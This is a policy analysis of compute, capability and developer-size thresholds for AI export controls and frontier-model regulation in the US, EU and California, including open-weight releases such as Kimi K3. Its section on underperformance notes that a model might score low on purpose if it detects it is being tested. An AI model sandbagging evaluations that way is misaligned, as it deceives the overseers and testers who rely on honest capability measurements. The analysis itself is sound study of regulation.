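Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months, or grew about 1.7-fold a year. Estimates for more recent models are higher. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a figure of about threefold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated about sixfold a year after placing models that had taken different tests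 on a single scale of capability. Researchers can combine such a scale with data on training compute to distinguish gains due to larger training runs from gains due to better software, an approach that Epoch AI also describes.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations to match a 10²⁶ model after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (Hernandez and Brown) | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Threefold (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*) | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
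| Sixfold (Ho and colleagues) | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |

At the sixfold rate, a developer could match a model that was just over the threshold in January 2025 with under three per cent of the compute in January 2027. The chip rules would not have stopped this, because BIS's exception for small orders allowed a buyer about 5,400 chips a year rated at 4,992 TPP, a quantity BIS considered well below what the most advanced models required. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, those chips could perform the required 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations in about 48 days. At the threefold rate, they would need about six months. So within two years, one buyer's exempt order might have been enough to train the kind of model whose weights BIS considered too dangerous to export freely.

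These calculations assume that a gain measured on large training runs is equally available on smaller ones, which is only partly true. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an analysis that accounts for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving about 2.6-fold for the rest. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which mixture of experts improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10²⁰ operations and fourfold in one of 10²⁵. A run of 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations is still very large, so a good part of the gain probably carries over. But extending the table for ten years would not justify the conclusion that anyone will be able to train such a model on a laptop.

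The best methods may also stay private for a while. A leading laboratory would then be the first to build a model of a given capability with less compute than the threshold, and an imitator without its methods would need more compute to match it.

Whether the threshold should fall or rise over time depends on its aim. If the aim is to control every model above a fixed level of danger, efficiency gains suggest lowering it. If the aim is to control only the frontier, the threshold should rise with the compute used in the largest training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that this compute has grown about fivefold a year. Starting from 10²⁶, two years of sixfold annual efficiency gains would lower a danger-based threshold to 2.8 × 10²⁴, while two years of fivefold annual growth would raise a frontier-based one to 2.5 × 10²⁷, a 900-fold difference. BIS wanted both to keep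 dangerous capabilities from adversaries and to leave models behind the frontier uncontrolled, and the single threshold that could do both in January 2025 could not have done so for long.

### The Claude models of 2026

On 4 December 2026, two weeks after BIS removed 4E091, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures relevant to the threshold. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many had used considerably fewer. According to backslashN, Anthropic later clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributed this efficiency to rapid algorithmic progress.

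By a simple count, the 2025 rule would not have covered most of the year's models from Anthropic, one of the leading developers. Anthropic could have sent their weights to Brazil, or given them to a company there, without a licence under 4E091. OpenAI's models fit the same pattern. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5 but does better on a range of benchmarks, including one of PhD-level science questions.

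The rule may still have covered the most dangerous models. Nesov points out that "most" is consistent with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the two models in the June 2026 letter, having used more than 10²⁶. Nesov thinks the models below the line were probably Opus 4.5 to 4.8 and possibly Opus 5. If so, the threshold would have covered roughly the models that worried the government most, at least among Anthropic's.

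Under BIS's counting rule, the control might have covered some of the other models too. Nesov suspects that Anthropic trained Opus 4.8 partly on the output of a larger Mythos model. If that output accounted for more than ten per cent of the training operations, BIS would have added the larger model's compute to the total. A teacher model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and a student trained with 7.3 × 10²⁵ would give a total of 3.7 × 10²⁶. Kaplan's figures are therefore not enough to determine how many Claude models 4E091 would have covered, but they show that a control based on a model's own compute would have missed a large share of them.

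The threshold would also have become even less effective over time. Nesov supposes that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods introduced in 2026 are about three times as efficient. A new model as capable as Fable 5 would then take about 10²⁶ operations, and any further improvement would put it below the threshold. These figures are guesses, but they illustrate the erosion calculation's prediction that the threshold covers the first model to reach a dangerous level and misses later ones trained with less compute.

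### The same proxy in Europe and California

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, and SB 53 use compute thresholds to regulate developers rather than exports. The EU threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 53's 10²⁶. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, it drops from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ in about 15 months. If it falls threefold a year, the same drop takes about 25 months, so even a threshold ten times lower would cover that capability for only a limited time longer.

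| | ECCN 4E091 | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 10²⁶ or more | More than 10²⁵ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count | Count |
| Generating synthetic data | Counts above a ten per cent share | Counts | No specific provision |
| Main effect | Licence needed to export closed weights | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties to test models and report incidents | Duties to publish safety information |
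| Who can change the number | BIS | European Commission | State legislature |

A developer can challenge the European presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it considers the model as capable as those above it.

California's definition includes later training that a developer applies to an earlier model, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The definitions reproduced by the California Department of Technology cover developers as soon as they begin training, if they intend to use enough compute. Every such developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. The most demanding duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the National Law Review.

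Wrongly classifying a model does much less harm to its developer under these laws than it would have under 4E091. In California, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to publish some documents. Under the 2025 export rule, the same developer could have faced a presumption of denial for a sale to a Brazilian bank. The case for mild consequences is stronger when the proxy is cruder, but outside the favoured countries BIS attached some of the harshest consequences in its rules.

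### Possible repairs

One fix is to change the threshold on a published schedule. BIS set no schedule for the 10²⁶ threshold, although it set one for chips in the same rule. The amount of computing power that an approved foreign data-centre company could install in one country was to rise eightfold, from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027. BIS based this schedule on how fast it expected frontier computing clusters to grow, and kept the allowance about a year behind them.

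A schedule gives companies time to plan, but it depends on a forecast, and forecasts of AI progress have a poor record. The law firm Kilpatrick (2025) cited an Epoch AI projection that about ten models would be at or above 10²⁶ operations by 2026. A regulator that expected capability to track such projections would have focused on the wrong models, given how much Anthropic achieved below that threshold.

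Regular reviews rely less on forecasts, but they can be slow. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the law's definitions every year. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. That is about 15 months after the signing, long enough for the compute needed to fall tenfold at the sixfold rate. The legislature must then pass any changes. According to the legislation tracker LegiPlex, an earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required a state agency to update its definition by regulation every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. An agency can move faster than a legislature, but companies then have less certainty about what the law will require.

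Regulators could also index the threshold, tying it to a measured rate of progress so that it changes automatically, but estimates of that rate vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year for efficiency gains. After two years, a threshold indexed to the low end would be 2.5 × 10²⁵ and one indexed to the high end would be 2.8 × 10²⁴, a ninefold difference. The rate also changes over time. Radar Digital reports an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that one measure of progress at OpenAI had improved four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in the previous four years.

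Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories use it, along with other measurements, to set common limits on AI development. An export threshold based on loss instead of compute would automatically account for better pretraining algorithms. But as Kaplan notes, loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. Companies also measure loss on different texts, so a government would have to choose a common test set and keep it out of the training data.

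If an indexed threshold fell to 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations, it would also cover models that many companies can afford to train, including foreign companies that use no American chips. BIS had excluded smaller models to avoid that problem, and a falling threshold would bring it back within a couple of years.

The most promising fix is to use compute only as a first filter. Officials would examine any model above the threshold and decide whether to require a licence after seeing what it could do. This keeps the main advantage of compute, early warning, and spares developers of large but harmless models from needing a licence. However, it would miss dangerous models below the threshold, which looks like a more serious error after Kaplan's disclosure than restricting harmless ones. A government could lower the threshold to 10²⁵ or less, but it would then have to examine many more models, and re-examine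 them as developers updated them. It could also copy the European approach and designate individual models below the threshold, if it learned of them in time.

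## Thresholds based on tested capability or developer size

Officials could also test what a model can do, and require a licence to export its weights if it performs well enough at a dangerous task. Or they could base the requirement on the developer's revenue and spending, assuming that only large companies build models worth controlling. Three American texts from June and July 2026 use triggers of these kinds, usually combined with training compute. All three deal with testing or domestic oversight, not exports, but a licence requirement for weights could use any of their triggers.

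### Designing a capability test

Regulators first have to choose which hazards to test for. A test for one hazard is easier to build, but a model that is poor at hacking may still be able to help someone make a biological weapon. A long list also has drawbacks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns that if a developer commits itself to a fixed list of safety requirements, 95 per cent of its compliance work may go to requirements that turn out to matter little, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. He says this has happened several times with Anthropic's own voluntary rules.

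Officials then have to turn the hazard into tasks and a passing score. For hacking, they might give the model programs with known flaws and count how many it can exploit. The result depends on how much computing power the model may use during the test. Most tests set a cap, and in *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that modest caps understate what models can do on cyber tasks.

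Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of breaking into a system on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64 per cent for 20 attempts and over 99 per cent for 100. An attacker needs only one success and can usually tell when an attempt has worked, so a test that allows a single attempt would badly understate the risk.

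Chance also affects the score. If the pass mark is 50 out of 100 tasks, a model that solves 45 per cent of such tasks in the long run has about an 18 per cent chance of reaching it. With 400 tasks and a pass mark of 200, the chance falls to about 2.5 per cent. A longer test is therefore less likely to flag a model whose true ability is just below the pass mark, but it costs more to write and run.

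Timing is harder to fix, because a reliable test has to wait for something close to the finished model. Pretraining loss gives developers an early forecast, as Kaplan notes, but it leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning. By the time a reliable test is possible, the developer's engineers have been working with the weights for months. If the model crosses the threshold, the deemed-export rule could require a licence from that day for every foreign engineer who still needs access, unless the control had an employee exemption like the one in 4E091. A government could instead treat every model above some level of training compute as controlled until a test clears it, but compute would then be the trigger again, and the test would only release models from control.

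The last choice is whether to test the model with its safeguards on. This makes sense for hosted access, because users have to get past them, but not for exported weights, because anyone who holds the file can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning. The same model could therefore reasonably be judged safe to offer through a website but unsafe to export.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. Agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other security and technology officials.

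The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It lets developers ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The public may wait longer, because the 30 days only cover the period before the release to partners.

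The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the new category to dual-use technologies such as sensors and lasers, which the Wassenaar Arrangement covers. It also warns that major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing them. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without statutory authority, and the order invokes none. But the disclaimer limits only what that section authorises, and another clause preserves departments' existing legal powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports. Ten days after the order,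 the department used that power to require licences for two Anthropic models. The wording of the order is compatible with that of the letter, although the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the two a stark contradiction. That compatibility might not reassure a developer deciding whether to volunteer.

OpenAI's experience suggests that the pressure was real. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, and said the government had asked it to. According to the Center for American Progress, a general release followed only after officials had agreed to it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites the episode as evidence that the order had in practice set up a preapproval system. Both organisations oppose the arrangement, but OpenAI's own statement supports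 the basic fact that the government requested the limited release.

The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not, although only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were known to have reviewed a draft. The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026) and in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the models it covers among the things outsiders did not know. The plan would exempt lower-cost "open" models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

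It isn't clear whether the threshold is absolute or relative to other models. The order calls for a threshold of cyber capability, which could stay fixed. The Center for American Progress describes covered models as those that match or exceed today's most advanced, a standard that rises as better models are released. Under a relative standard, a model dangerous enough to cover in June could fall below the threshold by December because better models had appeared, even though it was still as useful to an attacker.

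Test questions are worth keeping secret because a developer that knows the tasks can train its model to fail them, and because publishing working attacks on real software could be dangerous. But secrecy about the threshold makes errors harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models before the agencies decide. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on money from developers, so they could check classified work.

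Outside assessors would not help a developer predict the result, but the government could do so by publishing the hazard, the type of task, the pass mark and a practice test, and keeping only the real questions secret, as examination boards do. A developer could then run the practice test during training and roughly estimate how its model would score.

### Anthropic's proposal

In an essay published in June 2026, Amodei calls for mandatory third-party testing of models above a compute threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

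Anthropic's (2026) accompanying legislative proposal adds a size condition. A developer is covered if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Tests then help determine whether the government can act against a model, but not which developers are covered.

Compute and developer size therefore determine which models must be tested, and a dangerous model that falls outside those thresholds is exempt. When Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, it called the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might not be covered. The 2026 proposal uses a tenth of that figure and says a threshold based on capability may make sense later, as dangerous models become cheaper to train. A government agency would review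 the criteria at least once a year.

Developers would run their own tests in all four areas and publish a summary. Within six months of the law's enactment, each would also have to start using an independent evaluator with no financial interest in the company. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, get access to the most capable models, and publish its own view of the risks. Anthropic expects some companies to look for the most lenient evaluator. It suggests that the government rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, assign highly rated ones at random.

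One ground for government action is a finding that the models pose a significant risk of catastrophe "as deployed", even with their safeguards working. That wording fits a hosted service, but for exports of weights, BIS would need a second finding about the model without its safeguards. Evaluators could probably provide one, since the proposal already sets security rules for outsiders who get access to versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

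### The Obernolte–Trahan texts

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a draft AI bill on 4 June 2026. It called for independent safety audits and incident reports, and would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Obernolte introduced in July, has three tiers of developer. The amounts below are totals for the previous 36 months.

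| Tier | Trigger | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit; register with the Commerce Department |
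| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed outside organisation to assess its handling of catastrophic risk |

The operations include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as they did in 4E091. Under the bill, a developer must meet both the revenue and the spending conditions to reach the upper tiers, whereas Anthropic's proposal requires only one. Anthropic's proposal would therefore cover a laboratory that has spent $12 billion in three years on a model above 10²⁶ operations but has not yet sold anything. The bill would leave that laboratory in the lowest tier, with no outside assessment, although it may have one of the most capable models in the world.

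The bill allows the Commerce Department to raise the compute and size thresholds by regulation, but not to lower them. Raising them can reduce false alarms, which are likely to become more common. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded that regulators using compute thresholds would have to either deal with a large number of models or keep raising them.

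The bill tells officials to set thresholds that capture the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and to account for better algorithms. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the officials cannot lower it to cover models it misses. By Kaplan's figures, the bill's definition of a frontier model would already exclude most of the Claude models released in 2026, and only Congress could correct that.

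A clear advantage of size thresholds is that a company knows its own revenue and spending. It can tell months ahead that it is approaching a threshold, and it doesn't need a security clearance to find out whether it has crossed it. Size thresholds are also sensible in a law that requires audits, because they exempt firms that can't afford to be audited.

Thresholds based on developer size make less sense for export controls, because a start-up's weights are as useful to a hostile government as identical weights from a company with $50 billion in revenue. If the licence requirement depended on company size, a large company could need a licence to export a model that a small one could freely send abroad.

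### Underperformance and company splits

A developer that wants to stay below a capability threshold can lower a model's test score in several ways. It can submit an early version of the model, leave the safeguards on so that the model refuses the dangerous tasks, or limit the computing budget for the test. It can also train the model to fail anything that resembles the test, then restore the ability later with a little fine-tuning. A model might also underperform without the developer's knowledge if it detects that it is being tested.

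Testers can make all of this harder by choosing the model version, fine-tuning it, and setting the computing budget themselves. Penalties also help. Anthropic's proposal would prohibit intentionally misleading statements about required tests, and the bill would allow fines of up to $1 million a day for knowingly inaccurate model reports. The executive order has no penalty for a weak submission, and a developer that expects a high score can decline to submit the model.

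The obvious way to avoid a size threshold is to split the company. Suppose a developer earns $900 million a year from AI and spends $1.6 billion on AI research, which meets both size conditions in Anthropic's proposal. If it divides its business equally between two sister companies, each earns $450 million and spends $800 million, and neither meets either condition. The proposal's scope provisions include no rule on whether to count such companies together.

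The bill adds up the revenue and spending of a developer and its affiliates, so this split would fail. But it defines an affiliate as a company that controls another, or is controlled by it, "through an intermediary". Read literally, this definition excludes a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. Laws of this kind usually cover direct and indirect control, so the gap may be a drafting error. Even a corrected definition would not cover two independently owned companies working together under contract, one training the models and the other selling them.

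### A small firm with a strong hacking model

Suppose a start-up with 40 employees trains a closed model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations. It has earned $30 million and spent $200 million over the past three years. It concentrated its reinforcement learning on computer security, and the model now finds and exploits software flaws about as well as the leading companies' models. A customer in Brazil wants to buy a copy of the weights. If the United States had borrowed each trigger in turn to decide when an export needs a licence, the results would be as follows.

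| Trigger | Would the firm need a licence? |
|---|---|
| Compute threshold in 4E091 | No. The model used 3 per cent of 10²⁶ operations |
| Designation under the executive order | Only if the firm submitted the model and the NSA designated it |
| Anthropic's proposal | No. The model is below 10²⁵ operations, and the firm is too small |
| FRONTIER Act, any tier | No. The model is below 10²⁶ operations |
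| Mandatory capability test | Yes, if the test was good enough |

If the firm had used 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train the model, 4E091 and the bill's lowest tier would cover it. Anthropic's proposal and the bill's upper tiers still would not, because the firm is too small. A rule that combines a compute threshold with a size condition can therefore miss a model either because it was trained with too little compute or because its developer is too small.

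The results reverse for a large company that trains a translation model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Suppose the company has $20 billion in yearly revenue and spends $5 billion a year on AI, and the model is very poor at hacking and everything else on Anthropic's list. Every trigger based on compute or size covers the company, including the bill's top tier if the model is general enough to count. Only a capability test would let the company export the weights without a licence.

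The capability test does best in both cases, but only if the start-up's model is tested. A compute threshold used as a first filter would have to be below the 3 × 10²⁴ operations this firm used. Developers above the threshold could run a cheap standard screening test and report high scores, and officials would run the full test only on models that scored well. Officials would also need the power to test a model below the threshold if they had good reason to suspect it was dangerous.

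A firm that sells a hacking model has to tell customers how good it is, which would often give regulators a reason to test it. A firm that built one for its own use would be much harder to find. It could copy the weights to an overseas office without anyone outside the company having tested them.

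## Published weights and models made abroad

A developer could avoid ECCN 4E091 by publishing its model's weights, even if the model was large. The entry covered only closed models, and once the weights were on a public website, the EAR no longer applied to them. The developer could then send them to a bank in São Paulo or a laboratory in Beijing without a licence.

### What counts as published

The exclusion is older than 4E091 and applies to information of all kinds. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified software or technology is outside the EAR when someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The section's examples include subscriptions open to anyone, public libraries, talks at open conferences and posting on a public website, so uploading model weights to such a site is enough to publish them.

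Whether weights count as published depends on whether recipients may pass the file on. Lawfare reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute the file. Weights under a licence that forbids military use but allows redistribution would probably count as published too, because the licence restricts what people do with the weights, not who can have them. A developer that sends its weights to 500 approved universities, each of which promises not to share them, has not published them.

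The exclusion also covers unpublished material that someone submits to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers or conference organisers, intending to make it public once the journal or conference accepts it. The examples listed are manuscripts, datasets, formulas, algorithms and "some other representation of knowledge". A developer could argue that this allows it to share the weights of a model awaiting release with a Brazilian co-author. The argument would fail if the developer planned to publish the paper but not the weights.

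Section 734.7 does not specify who must make an item available for it to count as published, so it is unclear whether leaked weights would still be subject to the EAR. In the security guidelines that accompanied the 2025 rule, BIS exempted the "intentional publication" of weights, data or code. That wording does not settle the question, because a thief who posts stolen weights publishes them intentionally even though the developer did not intend their release. The answer would make little practical difference, since enforcement could punish the thief but not retrieve the copies.

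BIS keeps two kinds of published material under the EAR. One is certain encryption software, unless it meets conditions elsewhere in the regulations. The other is any file that is ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a firearm, or a firearm's frame or receiver. A weights file is similar to the firearm file in that a person with the right machine can use it without understanding how it works. BIS could have tried to write a third exception for the weights of dangerous models, although it would have had to defend it against the argument that weights are protected speech. Not controlling open models was therefore a policy choice, and BIS gave reasons for it.

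### Models derived from published weights

A closed model derived from published weights stayed outside 4E091 unless its private training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a limit of 25 per cent, whichever was higher. The percentage was based on the most advanced published model, which might not have been the one the company downloaded. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes it as a share of the operations used to train that most advanced model. Perkins Coie, another law firm, also gives 2.5 × 10²⁵ and 25 per cent, but WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) gives 10²⁵ and 10 per cent. A company that planned to add 2 × 10²⁵ operations could have got opposite answers from two firms about whether its model was controlled. BIS added to the confusion by giving yet another figure in its preamble.

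The entry covered a derived model only if it also reached 10²⁶ operations in total. The examples below assume that the most advanced published model took 8 × 10²⁵ operations, so the fixed limit applies.

| Published model | Private training added | Total | Does 4E091 cover the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10²⁵ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.04 × 10²⁶ | No. The added training is within the limit |
| 8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.06 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
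| 2 × 10²⁵ | 7 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁵ | No. The total is below 10²⁶ |

The percentage starts to matter when the most advanced published model passes 10²⁶ operations, because a quarter of 10²⁶ is 2.5 × 10²⁵. If someone published a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations, the limit would rise to 10²⁶. A company could then add private training equal to the entry's entire threshold without needing a licence.

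Even the fixed limit is generous. A chip rated at 312 trillion operations a second and running at 40 per cent of that speed would take about 56 million hours to perform 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. If such chips rent for $2 an hour, a company could spend about $110 million before it reached the limit. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that adapting a published model to a specialised task, including a military one, can cost as little as $200. The method it cites, QLoRA, trains a small set of extra weights on top of a compressed copy of the model. A company could run more than half a million $200 jobs before reaching the limit. Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below it, so BIS was evidently aiming at companies that use a published model as the starting point for a new frontier model.

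A developer might also have used the limit on its own model. It could have published the weights of an early version trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, then used another 2.4 × 10²⁵ for private reinforcement learning, which can greatly improve a model's coding or hacking skills. The finished model would have taken 1.14 × 10²⁶ operations, but the entry would not have covered it because it derived from published weights, unless BIS read the exclusion as covering only other companies' models.

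### Why BIS left open weights out

In a passage quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*, BIS judged that the benefits of open publication currently outweighed the risks. It was judging the open models of early 2025, which were well behind the closed models it expected to control. WilmerHale noted that BIS did not believe any existing model, open or closed, yet met the entry's description.

The Commerce Department had come to a similar view in its 2024 NTIA report. However, in a passage quoted in DailyAI's *US Dept. of Commerce policy endorses ‘open’ AI models*, NTIA warned that open weights could help countries of concern build stronger AI industries and "undercut the aims of U.S. chip controls". The exclusion also had a political reason, according to Just Security, which links it to the intense backlash against SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

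Critics argue that the exclusion left the rule with little effect. *The Open Weight Paradox* calls the control largely symbolic and compares it to restricting access to a factory while the blueprints are online. If anything, the comparison understates the problem, because a published weights file is like the factory's finished product, which the person who downloads it doesn't need to build.

The controls would also have given developers an odd incentive to publish their weights rather than share them narrowly. The Indian developer in Bangalore would have needed a licence to copy its weights to its own data centre in Germany, but it could have published them without one, making them available to anyone in Germany, China or Iran.

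Few leading companies would have published their weights just to avoid the licence requirement, though. Publishing its best model lets a company's competitors sell access to it, which would cost a developer with billions of dollars in revenue far more than applying for licences. The rule therefore still had practical effect on closed American frontier models, but because of the exclusion it could protect a capability only until somebody published a model that had it.

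The usual reply to the critics is that a licence cannot recall a public file. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that current governance frameworks are not equipped to handle the resulting risks. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* points out that a developer can't limit how fast someone else's hardware runs the model. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says that copies spread around the world within minutes and that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers.

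All of this is true of weights that are already public, but a government could require permission for the first upload, when one company still holds the only copies. The Tech Policy Press article argues for something close to this. It says that any mandatory safety review should include open models, and that a review would be ineffective unless the government could ban the models that fail. It also rejects the objection that safeguards on open models are pointless because users can remove them, since people can also remove them from closed models through fine-tuning or by training a new model on the closed model's answers. That comparison is weak, because the developer of a downloaded model cannot cut off a user who removes the safeguards by closing their account.

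Just Security favors assessing each model's risks and choosing a form of release to match, and says attempts to keep public information from particular countries would probably leak. A government could apply this case-by-case approach by requiring permission before a model's weights are first uploaded. But it could enforce the requirement only against developers within its reach, and in 2026 the strongest open models came from China.

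### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company backed by Alibaba, announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. With 2.8 trillion weights, it was the largest open-weight model to date, according to Tom's Hardware's *Moonshot releases 2.8 trillion parameter Kimi K3*. Moonshot said that K3 was still behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the company's own coding tests and in tests of longer tasks that a model carries out by itself.

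Outside testers broadly agreed. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis placed K3 just behind the top proprietary models. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that K3 ranked third on that firm's index, second on the Vals AI index and first on a leaderboard for building web pages. On launch day, Axios cautioned in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably the model handles real work. A Lawfare article in September still put it within one generation of the American frontier on independent measures.

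K3 would probably have fallen below 4E091's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. The model has 896 "experts", or groups of weights, and uses 16 of them for each token. Those 16 contain about 50 billion weights, and other parts of the model also process every token. If the total is 100 billion weights per token, Moonshot would have needed about 167 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, by the 6ND formula. With 78 trillion tokens, the higher of Nesov's guesses for the Claude Opus 4 models, training K3 would have taken 4.7 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half the threshold.

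That estimate leaves out reinforcement learning and any data that Moonshot took from other models. According to Uren, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If Moonshot did this on a large enough scale, BIS's rule for synthetic data would have added the stronger model's operations to K3's total. Dean Ball of OpenAI and the researcher Nathan Lambert doubted that distillation explained K3's performance.

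The count would have mattered for only 11 days in any case, because the weights became published technology on 27 July, which ended any jurisdiction BIS had over them. While they were private, the foreign direct product rule might have given BIS jurisdiction, since Moonshot's disclosures point to export-grade Nvidia chips and a second, unnamed supplier.

### How far behind open models are

The value of a control on American weights depends on how soon people can get an equivalent model elsewhere, which export lawyers call foreign availability. The best independent measure comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which found in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, depending on the skill measured. Uren reports that the institute compared Chinese open models from mid-April with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, so the comparison did not include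 K3.

Other estimates from the same month are shorter. Dubach's *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* reports that Epoch AI put the gap at only a few months on 19 July. Lambert estimated in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that it had shrunk from between six and nine months to perhaps three to five. He was judging mostly from Moonshot's release materials, before anyone outside the company could run the weights, so his figure deserves less confidence than the institute's. The gap also changes whenever either side releases a model.

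If a gap of four to seven months held, anyone could download a rough equivalent of the June 2026 frontier between October 2026 and January 2027. Even a control that worked perfectly on the American weights would have withheld the capability only until then.

A delay of a few months can still be useful. A software company with early access to a strong hacking model can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. The same delay hardly matters for a weapons programme that takes ten years. Just Security similarly concluded in August 2026 that export controls can gain time but no longer determine who leads.

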